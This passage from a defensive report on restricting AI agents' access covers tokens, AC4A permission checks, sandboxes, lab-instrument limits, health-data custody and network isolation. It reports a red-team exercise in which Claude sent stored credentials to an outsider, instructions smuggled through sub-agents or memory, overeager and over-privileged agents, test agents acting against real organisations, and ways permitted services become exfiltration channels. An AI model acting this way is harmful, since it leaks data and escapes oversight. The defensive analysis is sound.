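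The risk of a tool call often depends on its arguments, since the same tool can propose a change to a practice table or to a clinical dataset. Microsoft suggests setting limits by resource, data type and operation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, similarly lets users share folders as read-only, read-write or read-write without deletion. Read-write without deletion would suit an agent that adds files to an archive, but the team should still keep earlier versions because overwriting a file can destroy as much as deleting it.

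Limits on returned data work best when software filters the data before the model receives it. But a filter that drops the header row to save space may also remove the units, making confusion between milligrams and grams more likely.

A sub-agent should receive only those of the main agent's permissions that its job requires. The main agent should trust the sub-agent's report no more than the files it was based on. Anthropic warns that if a system trusts a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results, an attacker can use the sub-agent to get instructions past the system's defenses.

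Most of these settings apply to one call or one tool at a time. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions that no one approved as a whole. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems, so a team should review all of an agent's permissions together as well as each new request.

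### Giving the agent its own identity

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the researcher's account. That account probably opens her email and every repository she works on, which is far more than the agent needs for its task. The logs will also record the agent's actions under her name, so nobody can tell which of them deleted a file. If the agent misbehaves, the team can't lock it out without locking her out too. The agent could also approve a colleague's change request in her name when she hasn't read it.

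Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. It says investigations can stall even when the logs are complete, because the organisation never settled whose authority the agent was using. A useful log entry includes the agent's identity, role and scope, the resource, the action, the time and the person the agent was acting for.

Giving the agent its own identity creates a different problem, which security researchers call the confused deputy. An intermediary uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. Suppose the laboratory's agent is allowed to read the partner's folder but a visiting student is not. The student asks the agent to summarise the partner's measurements. If the file service checks only the agent's identity, the student gets the summary.

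Surapani and colleagues address this by tracing authority through a chain: the person who asks, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool. In a well-formed system, each passes on no more authority than it holds. One way to apply this to a single request is to take the overlap of three sets:

allowed = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task's grant covers

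The student's permissions don't include the folder, so the service refuses the request. For a job that runs every night without anyone asking, the service can use the named owner's permissions instead. Anthropic says it is still working out whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend. The overlap rule is one such blend.

Registering an agent doesn't restrict it until someone attaches rules to its identity, though a team could easily assume it does. Microsoft warns that in Conditional Access, its system for deciding who may sign in to what, agents' requests for tokens succeed by default. This is the reverse of a fail-safe default, so an organisation has to add a policy to block agents it hasn't approved. A policy for agent identities also doesn't cover the separate user accounts that some agents have.

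### Short-lived credentials

Microsoft advises keeping an agent's identity stable and making its permissions temporary. A common way to do this is with an access token, a signed piece of data that tells a service what the holder may do and until when. For the results table, it might work like this:

1. The harness proves the agent's identity to an issuing service and requests access for one task.
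2. The issuing service compares the request with the access grant. If the grant covers it, the service signs a token that names the repository, the operations and an expiry time one hour away.
3. The harness attaches the token to the agent's calls. The repository service checks the signature, the expiry time and the operation on every call.
4. After an hour the token stops working. The harness asks for another, and the issuing service refuses if the task has ended or the owner has withdrawn the grant.

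A one-hour token stolen at a random moment works for another half hour on average, while a stolen password works until someone changes it. A program can easily copy a dataset in half an hour, so a short lifetime helps most when the token's scope is also narrow.

Some tokens let a main agent narrow the access it passes to a helper while preventing the helper from widening it again. Zhou and Zhang mention a system called CAPMAS that uses such tokens, known as macaroons. The issuing service has a secret key *K* and computes a signature

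*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the key but impractical to reverse. To make the token read-only, the main agent writes that restriction as *r*₁ and computes

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁)

It gives the helper *r*₁ and *s*₁ but keeps *s*₀. A service that knows *K* can repeat both calculations and confirm that the restriction is still in place. The helper can add another restriction in the same way, but it would need *s*₀ to remove *r*₁, and it can't work out *s*₀ from *s*₁.

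Two helpers with valid tokens can still buy the same item twice, so the system also needs a shared record of what the whole task has used.

### Why keys stay outside the sandbox

An agent can work with services that require a credential without ever seeing the credential. The harness can keep it outside the sandbox, check each request the agent sends out, and add the credential only to the requests it accepts. Anthropic reasons that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox that never contained it, whether the threat comes from a careless user, an attacker or the model itself.

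In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a task that included sending stored cloud credentials to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in Claude's environment could have prevented the loss, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing message.

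Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store, outside the isolated machine where the agent's code runs. That code gets a session token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents similarly keeps credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs.

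Hiding the key from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. The agent can still ask the harness to use the key, and the harness will grant any request that its rules allow, which may include merging.

### How permission systems decide on a request

Many agent systems give an agent access to either all of a service or none of it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that controls access to smaller parts of a service. Its standard example is a calendar, where an agent that only has to add an event could otherwise also read or delete all the others.

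Each application first arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create. "Create" lets an agent add an entry without letting it alter existing ones. When an agent asks for the events in January 2024, AC4A processes the request as follows:

1. It intercepts the call before the calendar carries it out.
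2. A function supplied by the calendar examines the call and its arguments, then returns the permission required: read access to January 2024.
3. AC4A collects the agent's current permissions for the same action. Permission to create events doesn't count towards a request to read them.
4. It subtracts what each permission covers from what the call needs.
5. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it, tells the agent and shows the user which permission was missing.

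AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions together cover every resource the call needs. It starts with the set of needed resources, *R*₀ = *N*, and removes the set *H*ᵢ covered by each permission in turn, so that *R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ₋₁ \ *H*ᵢ. After all *k* permissions, *R*ₖ must be empty, which is equivalent to *N* ⊆ *H*₁ ∪ … ∪ *H*ₖ.

For the laboratory, opening a change request could require "create" permission on the results repository's change requests, and merging one could require "write" permission on its main version. The agent has only the first permission, so its attempts to merge fail, whatever reason it gives.

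Applications may do the subtraction approximately. Leaving too much in the remainder is safe, since it only causes unnecessary refusals, but leaving too little lets unauthorised calls through. Sharma and Grossman state a weaker condition, that the subtraction function must never return anything outside the original need. That isn't enough by itself, because a function that always returned an empty remainder would meet it and allow every call.

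The function that works out which permissions a call needs matters just as much. Suppose a call reads calendar events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, which is 46 days. If the function rounds up to whole months, it will require permission for 59 days, and an agent with permission for only those 46 will be refused. If the function reports only January, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit, and an agent with permission only for January will also see the first half of February. AC4A has no independent way to detect this error.

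AC4A also controls agents that use a web browser, by hiding parts of a page before the agent sees it. Anything the page's configuration doesn't mention stays visible. This keeps menus and headings usable, but a newly added panel of private data would be exposed until someone updated the configuration.

Zhou and Zhang review a system called SUDP that ties approval to one operation. The user approves a standardised description of the operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. In the earlier example of an agent with permission to email a summary to Alice, SUDP would prevent the message to Bob because the agent never receives a general credential for sending mail. The method suits rare and serious actions such as publishing a dataset, but a task with hundreds of small steps would need hundreds of approvals.

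MiniScope, another system in the review, reduces that burden by selecting permissions that cover a plan the agent proposes. The agent then works with those permissions for the session. This partly addresses the objection that an agent's needs are unknown in advance, although a bad plan will still lead to permissions that fit it.

### Tests, wrongful refusals and the burden on users

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A in two case studies. In one, an agent may play tic-tac-toe freely but needs permission to see or delete past games. AC4A denied the agent's request for the history, allowed it once the user granted read access, and still blocked the agent from deleting a game. The other is a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Case studies like these can show that the mechanism enforces a rule, but not how often it would block legitimate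 work over a month of research, which depends on the tasks and on how well people write the permissions.

AC4A offers four ways to handle a refusal, which place very different burdens on the user. The agent can ask for the missing permission or look for a way to do without it. A language model can also draft the permission for the user to confirm. In the fourth mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, the model writes and activates the permission itself. They say this isn't secure, because the only protection left is the log. A tired team may still be tempted to use it because it stops the interruptions.

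Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. That rate seems tolerable for most research, but it comes with letting 17% of overeager actions through. Putting the agent in a sandbox, where it could read files and write in its workspace but couldn't use the network by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, which is mostly used by programmers, so a biology group may see different rates.

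Using a sandbox seems better than asking a model to judge every command, at least for work on copies, because setting its limits once replaces many separate decisions.

Zhou and Zhang recommend testing what a system would still allow as well as what an agent does. If an agent never tries to merge, its log looks the same whether or not its credential permits merging. The team can check by using the agent's credential to attempt a merge in a disposable repository.

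### How OpenAI runs persistent agents

A persistent agent keeps running for days or longer and remembers earlier work. Its access is harder to limit because its task may have no clear end at which permissions should expire. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects to a user's files and messaging apps. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents of this kind insecure by default because they combine untrusted material, independent action, installable extensions and powerful system access in one loop. OpenClaw's documentation now describes a trusted gateway that runs separately from untrusted code and keeps credentials away from it.

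*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists five parts of OpenAI's approach to running persistent agents: trusted control-plane services, a sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability. A control plane is software that manages other software, for example by starting it and setting its permissions. Observability means keeping records that show staff what a system did. If the control plane is trusted and the agent is not, an agent that goes wrong shouldn't be able to change its own permissions.

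The sandbox comes from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Bolin (2026) explains in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* that Codex runs commands on a user's own computer within file and network limits that the user controls. OpenAI permits two modes for its internal use of Codex, one that can only read and one that can also write in the workspace. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use stored copies of pages.

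A persistent agent also has to recover from a crash without starting again. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's developer toolkit stores the agent's state outside the sandbox and can restore it in a new sandbox from the last checkpoint. This helps with long jobs, but stored state adds a risk that short tasks don't have. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions saved in an agent's memory will load again each time the agent starts. Replacing the sandbox won't remove those instructions, so the team has to decide which memories the agent keeps and who can inspect them.

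### Laboratory instruments

Some laboratory steps are irreversible, such as adding the wrong reagent to a patient's only sample. Narrow credentials keep an AI agent away from instruments it doesn't need, but a step it is authorised to take may still be irreversible.

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is meant to give agents a common way to operate equipment. Forlini (2026) reported its release as a research preview on 27 August 2026. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in the United States. The standard defines a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. An agent sends the driver "read" commands, to get a temperature for example, or "write" commands, to set one. Users can add facts that can't be found in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the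 device measures, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

The division between read and write access makes least privilege fairly easy to apply. An early user, a student at the University of Washington, had an agent watch a machine that copies DNA and halt it at the right moment. That agent needs the machine's readings and a stop command, but not the ability to set temperatures.

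An operating range limits the values that a write command may contain. For a setting *x*, the driver accepts the command only if

*L* ≤ *x* ≤ *U*

where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest safe values. Speed and angle limits for a robotic arm, which The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives as examples, work the same way. The range has to suit the experiment as well as the machine, because an incubator that can safely reach 80°C will kill cells long before that. Ranges also miss dangerous combinations. A heater and a solvent valve may each be within limits when using them together would start a fire.

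An interlock deals with combinations by blocking one operation unless another condition holds. A centrifuge won't spin with its lid open, and a laser shuts off when someone opens the enclosure. The most dependable interlocks are physical or electrical and don't rely on the agent's software, so they still work if the agent misreads a sensor or someone configures the driver badly. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and that machinery safety functions will soon need assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. That gives laboratories in Europe another reason to keep the interlock simple and independent of the model.

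Agents sometimes write a program to control an instrument instead of issuing each command themselves. Anthropic describes Claude adjusting a laser, watching the result through a camera and then writing a program that aligned the laser in a single command. Researchers can read such a program before it runs, which they can't do when an agent improvises. But the program may act too fast for anyone to intervene, and a check on the command that starts it doesn't cover the steps inside it. The driver or the device therefore has to enforce the limits on every step.

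A person should confirm any step that uses up scarce material before the machine starts it. The request should name the sample, the reagent and the amount. The person should check the bench as well as the screen, because the software may have the wrong tube on record. People pay less attention when requests are constant, so it makes sense to ask for confirmation only at the last point when stopping would still save the sample.

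Agents still need help because they can misunderstand physical events. When foam in protein samples caused errors at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude see that the problem was physical and not a software bug. An agent with the wrong diagnosis might keep retrying and use up more of the sample without any single attempt exceeding its permissions. Capping retries and total reagent volume would limit the loss.

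A success rate that is acceptable on one instrument may be too low on another. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent using MHS developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time. When it fails, someone has to adjust the laser. The same rate in a procedure that uses up its material could ruin 7 samples in 1,000. Anthropic says that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight and that it will build more safety evaluations with its partners during the preview.

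Until those results exist, a laboratory can begin with water or spare material and use real samples only after the whole procedure has worked. If a sample is large enough to divide, the team can also keep part of it in a freezer that the agent doesn't control.

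## Access to sensitive research data

A laboratory can't recall a patient's record after an AI agent has sent it to another company, whereas it can keep part of a sample in a freezer in case an agent ruins the rest. When data describes people's health, genes or finances, a data custodian decides who may use it, for what purpose and where, so the research team usually isn't free to take that risk on its own.

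### How custodians controlled access before agents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a typical process for controlled-access genomic data, which is genetic data that researchers may use only with approval. Under the data use agreement published by NIH, it works like this:

1. The lead researcher requests a dataset, names the senior people on the project and describes the research in a paragraph or two. If the team wants to use a cloud service, it may also have to name the service and its security standard.
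2. An official who can legally bind the university signs the request and confirms that the project has ethics approval, if it needs any.
3. A Data Access Committee decides whether to approve the request. The participants' consent limits what it can approve.
4. The team gets access for one year. It then either renews the project or closes it and destroys its copies.

A data use agreement is a contract that sets the terms for using data. NIH's agreement bars researchers from trying to identify participants and from sharing data with anyone outside the approved request. Ethics review is a separate step, in which a committee considers whether the research treats participants acceptably.

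Custodians used to send approved researchers a copy of the data and rely on the contract. UK Biobank (2026), which holds health data from volunteers, worked this way from 2012 until mid-2024, when it moved nearly all researchers to its own cloud platform. Many custodians now use a trusted research environment, a secure computing service where approved researchers analyse the data and only checked results leave. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study of 22 people who run such services, gives the example of a table with the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. A researcher may publish the finding that people over 60 on a certain drug went into hospital less often, but no individual's row leaves the environment.

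Many custodians organise their decisions around the Five Safes, which are five questions about a proposed use:

- Safe people: will these researchers use the data properly?
- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent misuse?
- Safe data: how easily could someone identify a participant from it?
- Safe outputs: do the results give away anything about an individual?

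The answers can compensate for one another. A custodian might give detailed records to a trained researcher in a locked-down environment, but publish only a coarse summary on its website.

### The Five Safes applied to an agent

*Agentic AI Security Considerations* argues that the Five Safes assume a designer has fixed the pipeline's steps in advance, and that agents break this assumption. This seems only half right, because custodians have long applied the Five Safes to human researchers, who also choose their next step after seeing a result. The bigger difficulty is that the framework relies on facts about people, such as that they can lose their jobs and work fairly slowly.

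**People.** A custodian trusts a researcher partly because she has signed an agreement and her institution can discipline her for breaking it. An agent can't sign an agreement or be disciplined. Tests such as Siren give a custodian some idea of how a model behaves, but the next version may behave differently. Shared accounts also make it harder to know who is using the data. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that someone was offering its de-identified participant data for sale on a Chinese consumer website, and found three listings. In two cases, the project's leader said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had exported the data through a registered colleague's account. These cases didn't involve an agent, but a platform that can't identify which person is using an account probably can't detect an agent using it either.

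**Projects.** Approval covers a stated research question. If an agent is asked what predicts hospital admission, it might test every column in the table and end up studying questions nobody approved. UK LLC, the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, which provides data from long-running population studies, raised this concern in December 2025. It said that modern models can predict a vast range of medical outcomes and that it regularly audits projects to check they stay within scope. Audits are needed because the same columns can answer many questions, and software that restricts access to columns can't control which questions they are used to answer.

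**Settings.** This is the Safe that most clearly fails to fit an agent using a hosted model, because the environment is supposed to keep the data in, but the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads. If the model runs inside the environment, this Safe works about as well for an agent as for a researcher, provided that the agent has no other way to send data out.

Custodians remove names, replace birth dates with years and give each project its own pseudonyms, so that researchers can't link records across projects. These steps sometimes miss identifying details. One operator in the interview study had supplied a column of hospital names in which a few entries were private addresses. It withdrew and replaced the data, and nothing left the environment. An agent using a hosted model could have sent those addresses to the model's provider before anyone noticed. *Why Trust Your Agent?*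 (2026) reports that users and systems tend to share too much sensitive data with models, even though models often perform as well with less. For example, an agent can often write an analysis program from the column names and a few invented rows.

Outputs are the files that a researcher asks to take out of the environment. Staff check them, usually by hand, for small groups and for concealed data, such as white text on a white page. An agent can produce far more files than a researcher, and if it reports to someone outside the environment, each reply is also an output. In the 2022 interview study, none of the 22 participants thought that software could replace human checkers, though eight were willing to use it as it improved. Opinions may have changed since then.

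Custodians can't assume that an agent's developers have dealt with any of this. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) reviewed 49 papers and found that about 18% fully demonstrated privacy protections, 28% did so partly and 53% not at all. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) found that over 90% of the systems it surveyed lacked explicit mechanisms for security, privacy and compliance. Both reviews cover published research systems, so a hospital's own installation may be better protected.

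### Person, software or extension of the researcher

Custodians have different procedures for people and for software, so a lot depends on which category an agent belongs to.

If an agent is treated as a person, it needs its own approval. NIH's Approved Users include the lead researcher and the staff, trainees and contractors she supervises. An agent doing a trainee's work doesn't fit this category, because Approved Users take on duties, including reporting violations, that only a person or institution can be held responsible for. Treating the agent as a person also leaves out the company that runs the model. NIH requires scientific contractors outside the researcher's institution to submit their own requests, and a model provider that receives the data raises the same concern.

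If the agent is treated as software, the custodian can approve a particular version running in a particular place with particular settings. This fits existing practice, since NIH may already require a team to name its cloud service and other outside systems. The weakness, as with any permission to run code, is that reviewers can't read the agent's programs before they run.

Treating an AI agent as an extension of the researcher makes her responsible for whatever it does. The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre takes this approach in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which holds users fully responsible for anything they produce with AI tools. This makes accountability clear, but a researcher may wrongly assume that her own approval to use the data also covers the agent. For example, users of PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records for research, agree not to share access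 with anyone else, but a hosted agent sends the records to another company.

The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes agentic AI as a shift from a tool to an agent that acts on behalf of users. This description leaves open how a data custodian should classify an agent, and the classification can vary by purpose. The custodian can assess the agent as software, hold a named researcher responsible for its actions and treat the model provider as an outside recipient of data. This combination seems better than any single classification because it considers both the researcher and the provider.

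### Where the data may remain

When a project closes, NIH expects the team to destroy its copies of the data and anything derived from it, including copies in cloud storage. The team may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to support published results. An AI agent makes deletion harder because it can leave data in places the team didn't choose.

The model provider's servers are the hardest place to inspect. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), which covers a widely used set of hospital records, warns that many services keep data by default. Even a service with a "zero data retention" policy may keep data in logs or temporary copies, and the policy may change without notice.

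The team's own logs are another copy of the data, since a complete log contains everything the agent read. *Agentic AI Security Considerations* recommends recording every tool call with its inputs and outputs, and claims that such audit trails have "no downside", but copying patient records into a log is a downside. The team still needs the log to investigate mistakes, so the log should stay inside the environment, under the same protection as the dataset. For routine reads, it may be enough to record which rows the agent opened, without their contents.

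If an agent's memory carries over from one project to the next, the agent could match people across projects by their other details, even when each project uses different pseudonyms. Each project therefore needs a separate memory that the team can delete.

Code written by an AI agent may contain real records, for instance if the agent copies a few rows into a test. People also make this mistake without AI. UK Biobank has reported that participant data ended up in code repositories unintentionally, and it suspended a major US university after one researcher handled data carelessly. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* bans participant-level data from any repository that unauthorised people can open. Deleting a row from the current file isn't enough, because the row remains in the earlier versions that teams keep for undoing an agent's bad edits.

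Finally, a model trained on the data may retain some of it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An overtrained model can reproduce records almost exactly. Even a model that doesn't may let someone work out whether a particular person was in the training data, which reveals that person's diagnosis if everyone in the dataset had the same disease. Nine of the 22 participants in the interview study said checking models, software and scripts for hidden data was very challenging. Removing one person's data from a trained model is also difficult, so a team may have to retrain or delete the model.

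### How permitted queries can disclose a person

Results that are safe to release separately can be unsafe to release together. Suppose a dataset covers the 24 employees of a small clinic. An agent counts how many have had treatment for depression, then repeats the count without the one employee over 65, perhaps because her age distorts the analysis. The difference between the two counts shows whether she has had treatment.

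| Group | Treated | Not treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Employees aged 65 or under | 8 | 15 | 23 |

Most trusted research environments require every figure to be based on a minimum number of people. Of the 22 participants in the interview study, seven reported a minimum of five, two reported a minimum of ten, and eight said that the minimum varied with the study. Every figure in the table meets a minimum of five, but anyone who knows who the oldest employee is can subtract 8 from 9 and learn that she has had treatment. If the second count had also been 9, they would have learned that she hadn't.

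In general, if *c*(*S*) is the number of people in group *S* with some condition, and *x* is one member of the group, then

*c*(*S*) − *c*(*S* without *x*) = 1 if *x* has the condition, and 0 otherwise

Checkers therefore have to compare each result with earlier ones, which means *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* results. If a researcher releases 10 tables, there are 45 pairs to check, but if an agent releases 200, there are 19,900. Some disclosures are possible only when three or more results are combined, or when a result is combined with a figure that another project has already published. All 22 participants recognised this risk, known as jigsaw identification, but their precautions varied.

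Rounding every count to the nearest 5 would hide the difference in the example, because 9 and 8 both become 10. But counts of 8 and 7 would become 10 and 5, and a reader who knew that the groups differed by one person could still work out that she had the condition. The custodian could also add a small random error to each answer. But if the system draws a new error every time, asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers cuts the typical error to a tenth. An agent might repeat a query that often just because its program has a loop in it. The custodian therefore has to limit the total number of queries or have the system always give the same answer to the same question.

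A sensible arrangement is to let the agent explore inside the environment and release only a few final tables, which a person checks as a set.

### What data holders allow

Four data holders have published rules about AI models. UK LLC last changed its policy on 21 May 2026. NIH's rules are in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), and UK Biobank's are in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*. PhysioNet covers online services in its 2025 notice and trained models in *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024).

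| Data holder | Using AI on the data | Taking out a model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | Researchers may train AI inside the environment with ethics approval, but may not bring in a pre-trained model | Not allowed |
| NIH | Researchers may train generative models if NIH approves the use. They may not put the data into public AI tools | They may share the model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users, and may not keep it after the project closes |
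| PhysioNet | It strongly recommends local models. An online service must not store the data | Researchers should treat the model as sensitive and share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data |
| UK Biobank | Researchers may use AI, but may not feed participant-level data into publicly available generative models | Allowed, unless the model could reproduce participant-level data or generate a synthetic equivalent |

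UK LLC has tightened its policy. In December 2025, researchers could ask to bring in a pre-trained model but could not take any model out. The policy now bars both "under any circumstances". Language models are pre-trained, so the rule excludes practically every current agent, though it doesn't mention agents. A team that wants to add AI to an approved project needs ethics approval for a novel or contentious method, and ultimately has to submit a new application. UK LLC says it will probably relax the restrictions on what researchers can bring in as it learns more about the risks.

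NIH also describes its limits as temporary. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explained that models may memorise and leak genomic data, and asked for advice on preventing this. NIH (2025) later proposed a wider revision of its data-sharing policy. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, which has entries up to mid-November 2026, still shows that proposal as under consideration, so the 2025 limits appear to remain in force.

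PhysioNet's position on online services is harder to interpret. Its 2025 notice says that the data use agreement prohibits sending data to third parties through an API, but it also says that researchers who use an online service should verify that the data won't be retained, used for training or reviewed by humans. A cautious team would run the model locally or ask PhysioNet first. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested particular services, including one from Microsoft, but the 2025 notice doesn't endorse any.

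The rules on releasing models differ on who should judge the risk. UK Biobank makes the researcher decide whether her model could reproduce participants' data. This allows harmless models to be released, but she may want to share the model and may not know how to test it. UK LLC's ban is easy to enforce, but it applies equally to a small model that could hardly store a record and a large one that could store thousands.

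For *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) held workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public to identify the risks of releasing trained models, the barriers to doing so and possible safeguards. They used the discussions and questionnaires to develop a risk assessment that a model must pass before the custodian considers releasing it. The Dementias Platform UK Data Portal now uses this assessment, and can also host a model securely so that outside researchers can test it without receiving a copy. Early feedback from stakeholders was favourable, but it can't show whether released models leak sensitive data. Practice elsewhere was divided in the interview study published in 2022, in which five of the 22 participants allowed researchers to export AI models, eight prohibited it and five were willing to consider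 it.

Policies that address agents directly are more general. In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommended never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (*Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). Taken literally, the second recommendation would keep agents away from patient records even if their access were narrow. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has also published a report on agents. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the report identifies the problems but gives no detailed guidance on solving them, and the ICO is developing a statutory code on AI. Dundee's policy doesn't mention agents by name, but it bans AI tools that run persistently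 in the background, which would include persistent agents.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes keeping outside agents away from confidential data. An outside agent would negotiate a well-defined task with the institution that holds the data, and the institution's own certified agent or a human expert would carry it out. The outside agent couldn't read individual records, but it could still learn about a person by requesting two counts that differ only in whether they include that person, so the institution would need to track which requests it had already answered.

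### The cost of delay and the alternatives

The main objection to these rules is that they delay research that could help patients. A team that decides to use AI partway through a UK LLC project has to apply again, even if the disclosure risk is small. NIH also requires teams to delete models when a project closes, which makes published results harder to check because other Approved Users can't test the models later. The burden is heaviest for institutions with little money or security staff. AMIA (2026), an association for medical informatics, asked NIH to adopt flexible rules based on risk, avoid prescriptive security standards that burden such institutions, and support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

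The objection is strong against rules that ignore how risky a particular use is, but weaker against controls on what leaves an environment. UK Biobank's platform had policies and technical restrictions against downloading participant data, but no check on the files that researchers took out. After the 2026 listings, UK Biobank closed the platform until it could introduce one. The closure delayed all the researchers at once, after years in which the lack of a check had saved them time.

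Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, can speed up work by letting an agent write and test a program before anyone applies for access. Results from synthetic data need to be confirmed on real records, because the imitation may miss rare conditions or unusual combinations. Synthetic data can also compromise privacy if the generator imitates the original too closely and reproduces real people's records. UK Biobank treats a model that can generate synthetic participant-level data as equivalent to direct access to the real data.

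Running a model locally avoids sending data to a provider. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, describes a project called PAIR that is building a reusable way to run language models on clinical records inside a secure environment. Another project is applying a model called Foresight to 57 million de-identified patient records in NHS England's environment. Local models require suitable hardware and staff, and one small enough for a hospital's computers may be less reliable or, like Qwen3-8B, more likely to choose excessive privileges. A local model can still overreach within the environment or write a patient's details into its results.

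Output checks deal with that last problem but take time. UK Biobank expects manual checks to require a lot of resources at its scale and plans to introduce an automated system in early 2027. HDR UK intends to develop shared guidelines for AI in trusted research environments during 2026–27, which might mean that each custodian doesn't have to develop its own procedure.

A team can combine these approaches today without giving an agent any sensitive data. The agent writes the program outside the environment using synthetic records. An approved researcher then reads the program and runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before release. This works best for analyses the team can specify in advance. When the program fails on real data, the researcher has to describe the problem to the agent in her own words, because the error message may contain a patient's record.

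## Internet access and isolated environments

A secure environment keeps patients' records private only if the agent inside it has no way to send them out. This is hard to arrange because agents need software packages, logins and storage, which usually involve connections to other computers. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations over the internet. The three had made different mistakes, and according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, treating the incidents as the same problem will lead to the wrong remedy.

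### Layers of isolation

An isolated environment usually has several boundaries, one outside another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the ones that the company now puts around models in training, and many research environments have some version of each:

- Process isolation limits what a program can do on the computer where it runs, such as which files it can open and whether it can act as an administrator. A container, the most common form, shares the core of the computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let the program out.
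- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. To reach the real computer, a program would have to break through the software that runs the simulation.
- Network isolation limits which addresses the machine can contact. If equipment outside the virtual machine does the blocking, a program can't remove the block even after taking full control of the machine.
- A cloud perimeter surrounds a whole cluster, a group of computers that work together. It controls the traffic entering and leaving the cluster, and it should also prevent any computer inside from changing those rules.

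These layers protect different things. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the team's own computers from the agent, but not other people's computers.

Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If two layers fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both fail with probability *p*₁*p*₂, so two layers that each fail 1% of the time would fail together only 0.01% of the time. But layers often depend on something in common, such as one administrator's account or one service that both let through. If that shared part fails with probability *q* and takes both layers with it, then

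P(both fail) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*₁*p*₂

With *q* at 0.5%, the result is about 0.51%, roughly 50 times higher than before. A third layer with the same dependency would barely reduce it. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI therefore calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

### How a permitted service becomes a way out

Suppose the laboratory's agent has no internet connection but sometimes needs a new software package to analyse a measurement. The usual solution is a package service on the laboratory's own network. When the agent requests a package, the service downloads it from a public site, keeps a copy and sends it to the agent.

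The agent's computer never contacts the internet, but the service does at the agent's request. If a flaw or a loose setting lets the agent choose what else the service fetches, the service becomes an outbound channel. The firewall may not block this traffic, because it comes from a service the firewall is configured to allow.

A team can work out the worst case before a run. Let *D* be the set of services that the agent can contact directly, and *R*(*s*) everything that service *s* can contact. The agent's possible reach is then at least as large as

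*D* ∪ ⋃ *R*(*s*), for every *s* in *D*

and larger still if those services can contact others. A well-built service keeps the agent far below this limit. The list is still worth making, because the agent's own network settings won't show these indirect routes. It should include the servers that collect logs and check logins, which people easily forget because the agent doesn't use them for its task.

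Shared services also connect agents to each other. If two agents can write to the same place, one can leave a message for the other, even when each has its own sandbox.

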